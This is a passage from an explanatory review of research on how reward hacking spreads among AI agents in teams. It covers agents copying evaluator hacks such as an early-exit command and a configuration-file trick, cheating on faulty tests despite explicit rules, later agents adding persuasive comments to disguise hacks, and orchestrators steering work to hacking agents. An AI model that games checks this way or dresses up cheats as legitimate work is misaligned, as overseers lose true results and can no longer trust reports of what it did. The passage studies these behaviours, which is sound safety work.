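A model that doesn't copy a hack may have recognised it and declined to use it. It may also have failed to understand the hack or been unable to make it work, which is why Hu and colleagues warn against reading every low copying rate as a sign of good alignment. The rate may also be low because the model solved the problem, in which case the criterion doesn't count anything it copied.

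The target version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B hacked in only 0.6% of its submissions after seeing ten references from the Qwen source, so ten examples were not enough to teach it the hack. A model of this size can clearly learn to do this, because the source is built on the same base model and regularly writes working configuration files.

The evidence for GPT-5.5 comes from a version of the experiment in which the model received an error report whenever a submission failed the leaky evaluator, then revised its code in the same conversation, for up to eight rounds. Among problems where the initial submission failed, Hu and colleagues measured how often the model then produced at least one confirmed hack. With the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 did so in 14.5% of cases after three references and 24.9% after ten. The results varied by nine or ten points between runs, but they show that GPT-5.5 can use the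 trick. It seems to have needed the trick less often, or to have avoided it until its own solution failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate also rose, from 3.8% to 19.2% with ten references, and Claude Opus 5's from 17.4% to 44.4%. Claude Opus 4.7's rate appears to fall, from 84.9% to 17.9%, but the two figures cover different sets of problems. When a model's first attempt is a successful hack, it passes the leaky evaluator and that problem is left out of the feedback test, so the test covers mainly problems on which the model had not hacked. For the same reason, the increases for other models don't mean equal increases across all problems. If a model fails 20% of its problems at first and hacks in a quarter of those after feedback, feedback adds hacks on 5% of all problems.

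Repeated failure might push a model towards hacking even if it had never seen a hack. The feedback experiment can't rule this out because it has no matching test with honest references. A related result suggests the effect is small. When coders worked from an honest plan and had up to sixteen attempts, none produced a confirmed hack on more than 1.0% of problems. That test did not include GPT-5.5.

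An obvious honest alternative to cheating can make it easier to tell whether an agent refused to copy a hack or was unable to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems with a faulty test that only a cheating program could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it had seen a colleague's accepted cheat, so lack of skill is very unlikely to explain why it didn't copy the cheat.

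### Shared memory

In the copying test, the researchers chose what the target read. Another experiment had twelve rounds per run. In each round, the source and the target solved the same new problem, and both submissions went into a shared memory along with the leaky evaluator's verdicts. The target could consult this memory in later rounds.

Hacks spread less by this route. With the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 28.7% of its submissions, Qwen3-235B in 16.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14.0%, Claude Opus 5 in 11.1% and GPT-5.5 in none. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 4.3%, compared with 76.7% after ten direct references.

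One likely reason for the lower rates is that the memory starts empty and fills with the target's own work as well as the source's, so the target sees its honest solutions beside the hacks. The instructions in the memory test also set correct solutions as the goal and told the target that it was responsible for its own task, whereas the copying test presented the earlier solutions as references to look at before starting. Hu and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, so the lower rates can't be attributed to memory itself.

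### Plans written by a hacking agent

A hack can also pass between agents that do different jobs. Hu and colleagues asked the two source agents, neither of which had been trained as a planner, to write plans in ordinary language for a separate coder to carry out. Instructions to hack appeared in 72% of the Qwen source's plans and 31% of the Gemma source's, so the habit was evidently not tied to writing programs.

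Almost all of the Qwen planner's hacking plans stated that the purpose was to get past the tests, while 31% of the Gemma planner's hacking plans presented the hack as a legitimate step.

Each coder worked under three arrangements: a single attempt, up to sixteen attempts with a fixed plan, and up to sixteen attempts with a planner that saw each failure and revised its plan. For runs with the Qwen planner, the table shows the share of problems on which each coder produced at least one confirmed hack, next to its copying rate from the earlier experiment.

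| Coder | Copying, 10 references | Plan, one attempt | Fixed plan, repeated attempts | Revised plan, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
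| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

With an honest Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the planner, no coder hacked when given one attempt, and repeated attempts produced hacks on at most 1.0% of problems. The Gemma planner had much less influence than the Qwen planner, and the highest hack rate for any coder paired with it was 6.1%.

The ranking of models by how often they hack almost reverses between copying code and following a plan. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the hack when given ten references from the Qwen source, but it often carried out the hack when a plan described it explicitly, so its zero in the copying test did not reflect a refusal to hack. Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from code more than any other model at ten references, but seldom followed a plan to do the same thing. Perhaps it declined because the plan stated the purpose openly, while the code left it to be inferred. A model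 that resists one route may be open to another, so testing only one route can be very misleading.

Letting the planner revise its plan made reward hacking considerably worse for Llama and the larger Qwen coder. When honest code failed, the planner had another chance to recommend the hack. For the commercial models, most of the increase already appeared with a fixed plan.

### When a hack spreads and when it dies out

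In the cases so far, the agent that introduced the hack was always present. A hack could also keep circulating after that agent has gone, which is more worrying. Whether it can depends on how copied hacks compete with other work that passes. Hu and colleagues describe this competition with a simple model.

Suppose a share x of one agent's passing submissions are hacks, and the next agent reads k of these submissions, chosen at random. When hacks are rare, the chance that exactly one of the k is a hack is about kx, and the chance of two or more is small enough to ignore. If the next agent writes a confirmed hack with probability θ₁ after seeing exactly one, hacks make up about kxθ₁ of its attempts.

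The same agent also produces passing work that isn't a confirmed hack. Let u₀ be the probability of this when it has seen no hacked references. Only passing submissions reach the following agent, so the share of hacks among them is approximately

x_next ≈ kθ₁x / u₀ = R · x

where

R = k × θ₁ / u₀

The *propagation factor*, R, works much like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. A small share of hacks grows from one agent to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

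Take agents that each read five references and have a 12% chance of hacking after seeing one hack, so that kθ₁ is 0.6. If 2% of the passing submissions are hacks, about 10% of attempts involve a hacked reference, and about 1.2% of attempts become hacks. What happens next depends on how well the agents do the real task:

| | Hard tasks | Easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success, u₀ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
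| Propagation factor, R | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Hacks among passing work at the start | 2% | 2% |
| After one agent | about 3% | about 1.5% |
| After four agents | about 10% | about 0.6% |

The agents are equally likely to hack in both columns. On the easier tasks, twice as much honest work passes as on the harder ones, enough that hacks become a smaller share of the passing work even as they spread.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily have a lower R. It solves more problems honestly, which raises u₀, but it may also be better at making a copied trick work, which raises θ₁. Reading more references increases R in proportion only if θ₁ stays the same, and it may not, because one hack among ten references may well be less persuasive than one among three.

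The derivation assumes that references are independent random draws with replacement. It also assumes that an agent's response depends only on how many hacked references it sees, and that this relationship stays the same along the chain. Agents never produce confirmed hacks without seeing one, and some work other than confirmed hacks always passes. Calling u₀ the honest success rate is a simplification, because it includes programs that pass by containing the expected test answers without solving the problem.

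R describes only whether a rare hack can become established, so an R below 1 doesn't make a team safe from hacks that are already common. Suppose an agent ignores a single hacked reference but always hacks when most of its references are hacks. R is then zero, because θ₁ is zero, but agents that draw their references from a library made up mostly of hacks would keep producing more.

Even with R above 1, a rare hack may disappear by chance. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of being a hack, an agent making 50 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of producing at least one, and an agent making 200 has about a 91% chance. Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough attempts per agent, hacks will probably reach a given share and stay above it for a chosen number of further agents. The theorem assumes that the expected share keeps growing until it passes that level and then stays above it.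 Larger teams therefore give a hack more chances to survive early on.

### Chains of agents after the source has left

To test whether hacks persist, Hu and colleagues set up chains of six agents built on the same model. The first agent read passing submissions from a trained source. Each later agent read only passing submissions from the agent before it, and nobody removed hacks along the way.

On the full set of 163 problems, correct work generally diluted the hacks. The researchers then repeated the chains on problems that were hard for each model, defined as those where its programs passed the strict evaluator in at most four of eight attempts. On these problems, hacks survived in several chains. With the configuration-file hack from the Qwen source, rates stayed high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and declined but did not reach zero in several other models. With the early-exit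 hack from the Gemma source, hacking persisted in Claude Opus 5 and grew substantially in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether each agent read three, five or ten references. The results were qualitatively the same when the hard set included problems that a model solved up to 75% of the time.

The hack changed as it passed along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. The Gemma source had usually submitted only the exit command. Later agents placed the command inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it. Claude Opus 4.8 rated these comments on a scale from 0 (no justification) to 5 (might convince a careful engineer). Across nine chains, justifications became more common and more persuasive.

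Justifications will become more common, without any agent intending it, if a hack with a convincing justification is more likely to be copied than one without, and the copies keep the justification. The estimates of R fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro one hacked reference and four correct ones on hard problems, and measured how often it hacked. R was 3.40 for hacks with a justification (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 for hacks without one. Once justified hacks had become widespread, the share of hacks in the chain rose sharply between the second and third agents.

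In the comparison cases (Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets), R was below 1 with or without justifications, and the hacks died out as expected. The researchers used keywords to separate justified hacks from unjustified ones, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the amount of ordinary code around the exit command. The result also conflicts with the simple model's assumption that θ₁ stays constant along a chain. A hack can start with R below 1 and cross the threshold after agents have rewritten it.

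The rewritten hack was also more effective outside the chain. Hu and colleagues used the sixth Gemini 3.1 Pro agent as a new source and repeated the copying test with ten references. Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1% of its submissions, up from 15.6% with the original Gemma source. The rate rose from 14.7% to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.6% to 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, but was only 1.4% for GPT-5.5. In the experiment with feedback, the rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0.0% to 38.1%. The new source's hack also spread more through shared memory, where the rate for Qwen3-235B rose from 19.7% to 61.3%.

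The researchers then tested the dilution effect directly by adding correct submissions to Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard-task chains. If each candidate submission has a probability π of coming from this added supply, the propagation factor becomes

R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π)

The added work lowers R by replacing some of the agent's own hacks and by enlarging the pool of honest work. In the example with kθ₁ = 0.6 and u₀ = 0.4, R falls to 1 when one candidate in six comes from the supply. For the real chains, the estimated share needed to bring R down to 1 was 53%.

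| Candidates from the added supply | What happened to the hacks |
|---|---|
| none | grew |
| 36% | persisted |
| 53% | declined |
| 69% | no longer shared by the third agent in any chain |

This is a better test of the theory than the earlier chains because the researchers varied the amount of passing honest work while starting every condition from the same submissions. But it used only three chains per condition and one model, and the estimates of θ₁ and u₀ came from that same model on the same problems. In these chains, once the hack had acquired its justifications, it stopped spreading only when correct solutions made up roughly half of all candidates.

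A team can also counteract the dilution of hacks. Hu and colleagues found that an orchestrator may favour the hacking agent and that hacks can survive when another agent combines several submissions. Both effects can expose later readers to more hacks, while code review reduces that exposure.

### How far the results reach

The source agents were artificial in that the researchers supplied documents about the exact tricks that the leaky evaluator allowed. The experiments show that such agents can pass on their hacks, but not how often ordinary training produces them. All the tasks were Python programming problems, and the count covers only three tricks. The targets' weights never changed, so the experiments also don't show that a target would keep hacking after losing access to the other agents' work.

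Other research makes it less likely that propagation depends on these particular sources. Vaid cites Muralimohan and colleagues (2026) and Hu and colleagues as showing that reward hacking can pass between agents. Vaid also observed copying among ordinary released models whose instructions forbade the cheat. In Hu and colleagues' copying test, the target's instructions did not forbid the cheat. They also described every reference as having passed the grader, so the test can't show whether the target was influenced by the method itself or by its apparent approval.

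## How acceptance labels, rejections and warnings affect copying

Vaid ran 17 experiments to separate the effect of a colleague's code from the effect of its apparent approval. Of the 20,111 agent sessions, 16,129 used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results below are from that model unless another is named. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing the sample size, the main comparison and a predicted range before it began. The paper is a single-author preprint dated 20 November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Vaid has equity in a start-up that builds multi-agent simulations.

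### A test that honest work cannot pass

Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created these problems by having a language model change an expected answer in an existing test file, for example from 2 to 3. A program can then pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate directly measures cheating and no strict evaluator is needed.

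Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On problems with two contradictory tests, it cheated in up to 92% of cases under loose instructions. With instructions to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%.

Vaid prohibited agents from changing or bypassing the tests and from writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task as specified was to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could therefore either report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Software flagged suspected cheats, and language models then checked them without knowing which condition the agent was in. A general formula that happened to fit all the visible tests counted as honest.

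### The first cheats

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted", and all other code was labeled "rejected". In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated even though the record was empty.

The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, saying that a submission is accepted when its code passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record did not receive it, only 4 of 68 cheated. Team size had no apparent effect. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

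The sentence was accurate, and the instructions still included the rule against cheating. But agents learned from it what the proxy was, and on these problems they could satisfy the proxy only by breaking the rule. Most real tasks have an honest solution that passes, so the 33% does not estimate how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work.

### What one accepted cheat adds

In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing an accepted cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. The first-round cheating rate was 33%. If cheating had been equally likely on every problem, only about one in five teams of 4, and almost no teams of 16, would have had an entirely honest record. The honest records must have come mostly from problems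 on which agents were unlikely to cheat anyway.

Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single cheat produced most of the effect. Seeing an accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

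These conditions favour the spread of hacks because almost no honest work can pass, which makes nearly every accepted entry a hack. In Hu and colleagues' chains, by contrast, honest work that passed could dilute the hacks.

### Permission or method

There are two main explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, by suggesting that the team tolerates the cheat. Or the record may supply a method, because the agent's correct programs keep failing and a teammate's code shows one that works. Vaid's counts can be arranged to compare the two:

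| | No information about acceptance | Told what gets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

There is little reason to choose one explanation and discard the other, because each accounts for a large increase in cheating on its own. The odds of cheating (the number of agents that cheat for each one that doesn't) are about 13 times higher with the acceptance information alone and about 29 times higher with the cheat alone. If the two effects multiplied, about 96% of agents would cheat when both were present. In the bottom right cell, where agents saw both the acceptance sentence and the labels, 96% did. The four figures come from three experiments with partly different sets of problems, so the close match is partly luck.

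The acceptance sentence and the labels partly duplicate each other. Removing only the labels left copying at 74 of 84, and removing only the sentence left it at 68 of 84. An agent that knows the acceptance rule and sees code that passes can work out that the code was accepted.

A teammate's cheat also shows an agent what its colleagues do, which could influence the agent even if it learned nothing from the code. This social effect seems modest. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. A chat message from the cheater endorsing the approach made almost no difference (53 of 84 with the message, 54 without it). In group decisions, by contrast, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that endorsement by peers increased conformity towards a speaker.

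The code's appearance affected copying much more than the label did. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If the label alone determined copying, a badly presented cheat should spread about as well as a convincing one.

Majority pressure is also a poor fit. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of other agents' opinions and asked them to choose between two positions, such as globalism and nationalism. Let m be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when all the others hold the second position to +1 when all hold the first. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first position followed an S-shaped curve:

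P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own bias. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when the record had no labels and one of six teammates had cheated. If cheating is the first position, m is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67, and the formula gives a majority of cheats only if h is above 0.67. But agents with that much bias would also mostly cheat when the record was empty and m was 0, and almost none did. One program that passed had more influence than five that failed. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no task to solve, so a minority could not offer a working method.

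Permission can still strongly affect behaviour when there is no method to learn. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend suppliers under an environmental regulation covering large purchases. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, and every agent could see the whole list, so choosing an uncertified one took no skill. When a manager gave general authorisation to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. A manager's authorisation is much more explicit than a label from a program that runs tests. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found about as much conformity after a casual remark from a few peers as after an executive mandate, so weak signs of approval may be enough.

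Some agents may also have believed that the faulty test was right. When Vaid added a note to the accepted record admitting that the test was faulty, the share of agents passing the test roughly halved for GPT-4.1 (from 86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (from 61% to 32%). For GPT-5.6 Luna, it dropped only 14 points, to 81%. Much of the apparent cheating by the first two models may therefore have begun as an attempt to meet a requirement they thought was valid. That mistake does not explain the agents that continued after reading the note.

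Evidence from the models' reasoning and internal activations weakly suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the real cause. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but their 95% intervals overlap.

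### Rejecting a cheat after others can see it

If agents treat the acceptance label as permission, withdrawing it should reduce copying. Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, close to the 64% for a cheat with no acceptance information. The reversal seems to have removed most of the permission while leaving the method available to copy.

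The penalty may account for part of the drop, since Vaid did not test a reversal without one. Okamoto and colleagues found that news of a fine for a peer company could sharply raise compliance with a weakly enforced regulation, from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models.

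In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected each submission. It accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This is far below the rate after an accepted cheat, but about five times the rate for agents working alone. Rejected cheats did not count as finished work, but their code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected code from the record would stop the copying.

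The 34% is also well below the rate in the experiments with automatic labels, where most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. The reviewer experiment differed from those in several ways, so the gap doesn't prove that a reviewer's rejection deters copying more than a program's does.

### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents can reduce cheating by warning their teammates. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In the experiment where one of six teammates had cheated, the number fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

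The warning worked even though the cheat was still in view, so seeing the cheat was not enough to make most agents use it. A warning that explains the fault does more than add a dissenting voice, because it gives the agent a reason to distrust the test and reminds it of the rule. Dissent has had mixed effects in other settings. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes experiments on visual tasks in which a few correct peers reduced conformity, and experiments on multiple-choice questions in which a single correct ally increased it in most models.

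The warning appeared much less effective once the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. Vaid concludes that a warning works before acceptance and largely fails afterwards. Part of this contrast arises because more agents cheat without a warning when the cheat is labelled as accepted. Vaid estimates that the warning divided the odds of cheating by about 25 without the label and by about 7 with it. But if 96% of agents would cheat without a warning, the odds are 24 to 1, so even a warning that divided them by 25 would leave about half the agents cheating.

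The experiment also compared accepted records with unlabelled ones. It did not vary whether the warning came before or after the acceptance. An early warning might separately help by preventing the first accepted cheat.

Placement may also matter. Copying barely changed when an accepted record included an honest agent's note, placed above its code, explaining why it had stopped (78 of 84 agents copied, against 81 without the note). This could be because agents pay less attention to notes in the record than to chat, or because the cheat was already accepted.

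### New problems and larger networks

An accepted cheat on one problem can affect an agent's work on the next, at least while the earlier work remains in the conversation. After agents had finished one problem, Vaid gave them a second with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Most agents in the first group had probably cheated on the first problem too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a cheat from that of using one.

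The difference nearly disappeared, at 39% versus 32%, when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The weights were the same throughout, so the habit seems to have depended on the full conversation. Notes that described the trick explicitly might pass on more of the habit, as the hacking plans in Hu and colleagues' experiments did.

Vaid studied spread on a larger scale with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without acceptance labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted correct code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.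 When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end.

The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cases. Even if all six of its neighbours copied it, they would make up only 3% of the 191 agents in each network that were not planted. The rest of the 11% may have started cheating after seeing honest programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, and none did when the record was empty. Agents can therefore start cheating without being given permission or a method, once they learn that honest work will not pass.

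On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 sessions. Each agent worked on only one problem, so this doesn't appear to be a follow-up task for agents that had already cheated. These sessions are about a third of the experiment's 9,167, which suggests that four of the twelve networks worked on this problem from the start. If so, the evidence that cheating grows through a network comes from one problem, and the planted cheat did not spread at all on another. If the 44% and 2% in the comparison between neighbours combine both problems, part of the gap arises because agents on a problem where cheating is common are more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours that cheat.

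### Why models rank differently in different studies

Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied hacks and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The two studies share no commercial models, so changes between versions could explain part of the reversal. Claude Opus 5 already copied much less than Opus 4.7 in Hu and colleagues' test. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

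The instructions also differed. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a permitted way to stop, while Hu and colleagues' copying test had neither. A model that follows explicit rules closely might therefore copy freely in Hu's test and never in Vaid's. But models from the same developer can respond differently to being given a way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a larger software task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Claude Opus 5.5 used the equivalent option in Vaid's test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

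A third difference is whether honest work can succeed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but did so more often after its own code failed. Every honest program fails on a problem with a faulty test, so a model that hacks only after failing will hack much more often on such problems.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) supports the result for Claude. On a separate set of impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. When the models answered written dilemmas, all three rejected the shortcut in all 200 cases, so their answers did not reveal the difference in how they behaved on the coding tasks.

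The finding should not be extended to every kind of hack or every Anthropic model, given results on ordinary software benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured reward hacking among SWE-Bench Pro tasks that models appeared to have passed. The rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Anthropic's later Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests did not hold constant the agents' access to the network or the code's version history, so the agents may have had shortcuts that Vaid's did not. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record comes from problems where a visible test was faulty, the rule against gaming that test was explicit, and reporting the fault was an accepted way to finish.

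## Choosing agents and answers by a score that can be gamed

A team's results can get worse even if none of its agents copies a hack or otherwise changes. An agent that hacks gets more work when an orchestrator assigns jobs by past scores, and more of its answers are chosen when the team keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi calls this selection-induced concentration. Over many choices, the team as a whole can adapt even though no agent learns, because past scores determine who gets the next job.

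Agents can game a score without knowing what it rewards. In one version of the market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents drifted towards using fewer tokens and giving less accurate answers, although the researchers neither told them the payment rule nor gave them feedback.

### How selection lowers true success

Suppose an orchestrator has four coders. Three are honest and solve 30% of their jobs, and the automatic check passes only those. The fourth hacks, so 90% of its submissions pass but only 10% solve the job. If the hacker gets a share h of the work, the team's results are

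measured success = 0.3 + 0.6h

true success = 0.3 − 0.2h

Every ten points of work that the orchestrator moves to the hacker add 6 points to measured success and take 2 from true success.

| How the orchestrator assigns jobs | Hacker's share | Measured success | True success | Accepted work that is hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coders only | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 45% | 25% | 44% |
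| In proportion to pass rate | 50% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| In proportion to the square of pass rate | 75% | 75% | 15% | 80% |
| Everything to the highest pass rate | 100% | 90% | 10% | 89% |

A rule that only mildly favors high-scoring agents can still give one agent most of the work when it is applied repeatedly. If the orchestrator divides each round's jobs in proportion to the number each coder got accepted in the previous round, the hacker's share rises from 25% to 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. By the fifth round, measured success is 88%, while true success is 11%.

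Selection by a flawed score doesn't always do harm. Let s be a coder's pass rate and q the share of jobs it really solves. Moving from equal shares to shares proportional to s changes the team's true success by

Cov(s, q) / mean(s)

where the covariance, Cov(s, q), is positive if coders with higher pass rates also tend to solve more. In the example it is −0.0225, and dividing by the mean pass rate of 0.45 gives the loss of 5 points. The corresponding change in measured success is Var(s) / mean(s), which can't be negative. Measured success therefore rises whenever the pass rates differ, whether the selection helps or hurts. If the hacker solved 35% of its jobs instead of 10%, the orchestrator would be right to prefer it, though for the wrong reason.

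The table also suggests that a team should rely less on the top score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with models that control robots from images and instructions. The researchers drew at random from 75 candidate actions, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top scorer. This helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. Relying less on the top score reduces the influence of accurate scores as well as inflated ones.

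*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes giving each agent a reputation that influences its chance of getting the next task. The reputation is a moving average of the agent's performance scores, so old results gradually lose weight. If each new score counts for 20% and everyone starts at 0.5, then after ten jobs the hacker in the example would have a reputation of about 0.86 on average, and an honest coder about 0.32. The paper argues that agents will behave well to protect their reputations, but this works only if the performance score measures good behaviour. The fading of old results lets an agent recover from past mistakes, but it doesn't lower the reputation of a hacker whose new submissions keep passing.

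### An orchestrator choosing among coders

Hu and colleagues tested whether real models make this mistake. For each problem, an orchestrator picked one of four coders. One was a source agent, a small model they had trained against the leaky evaluator. The others were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The orchestrator saw only anonymous labels and a scoreboard listing each coder's pass rate on the leaky evaluator, earlier submissions, size and cost. Only the chosen coder wrote a solution, and its result went onto the scoreboard before the next choice.

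Hu and colleagues invented the agents' sizes and costs. They gave the source agent a relative cost of 2 and the other three agents costs of 1, 4 and 8. They told the orchestrator to get as many tasks as possible solved correctly while keeping costs down. In a matched control, they replaced the source agent with the ordinary version of the same small model and kept its label, size and cost unchanged. Several orchestrators chose the hacking version more often than the ordinary one.

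Part of the preference for the hacking agent could have come from its low cost. To check this, Hu and colleagues removed the sizes and costs and asked the orchestrator only to maximise the number of correctly solved tasks. They used the first four rounds to give each coder one task, and excluded those rounds from the results. Several orchestrators still chose the hacking version substantially more often than the ordinary one.

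The orchestrators could see evidence against the hacker in its earlier code. Commercial models saw every earlier submission, and open models saw the last six from each coder. The orchestrators that preferred the hacker either failed to recognise the tricks in its code or gave more weight to its pass rate, and the experiment can't show which. Comparing the hacker with an honest coder that has the same pass rate would show whether the visible tricks counted against it.

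An orchestrator that tries one coder at a time also learns nothing about the coders it doesn't pick. In the four-coder example, an honest coder has a 70% chance of failing its first job. After each coder has done one job, there is a 31% chance that only the hacker has passed (0.9 × 0.7³). An orchestrator that picks the coder with the best record may then rarely try the others again.

Hu and colleagues point out that selection and copying can reinforce each other. If the team shares its submissions, giving the hacker more work exposes the other agents to more of its code. It also means the honest coders contribute less of the passing work that would otherwise dilute the hacks. In the example, hacks make up 44% of accepted work when the coders have equal shares and 67% when jobs are assigned according to pass rates. The researchers tested routing and copying separately, so their results don't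 show how large the combined effect would be.

### Combining several answers

A team can also have every coder attempt the same problem and let another agent, the aggregator, produce the final answer. Hu and colleagues gave an aggregator four anonymous submissions, one from a source agent and one each from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The aggregator saw each submission's code and whether it had passed the leaky evaluator. It could choose one submission, combine several or write its own.

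They looked only at problems where the source agent's submission passed, and split them by whether any of the other three also passed. For seven of the fourteen aggregators, the table gives the share of final answers that were confirmed hacks.

| Aggregator | Qwen source, no other pass | Qwen source, another pass | Gemma source, no other pass | Gemma source, another pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 0.4% | 42.7% | 0.0% |
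| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.6% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No aggregator delivered a confirmed hack in more than 0.9% of cases when another coder had passed, but ten of the fourteen delivered at least one when no other coder had. The percentages imply that the second group contained only about 13 problems with the Qwen source and 32 with the Gemma source, so Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 23.1% is 3 problems out of 13.

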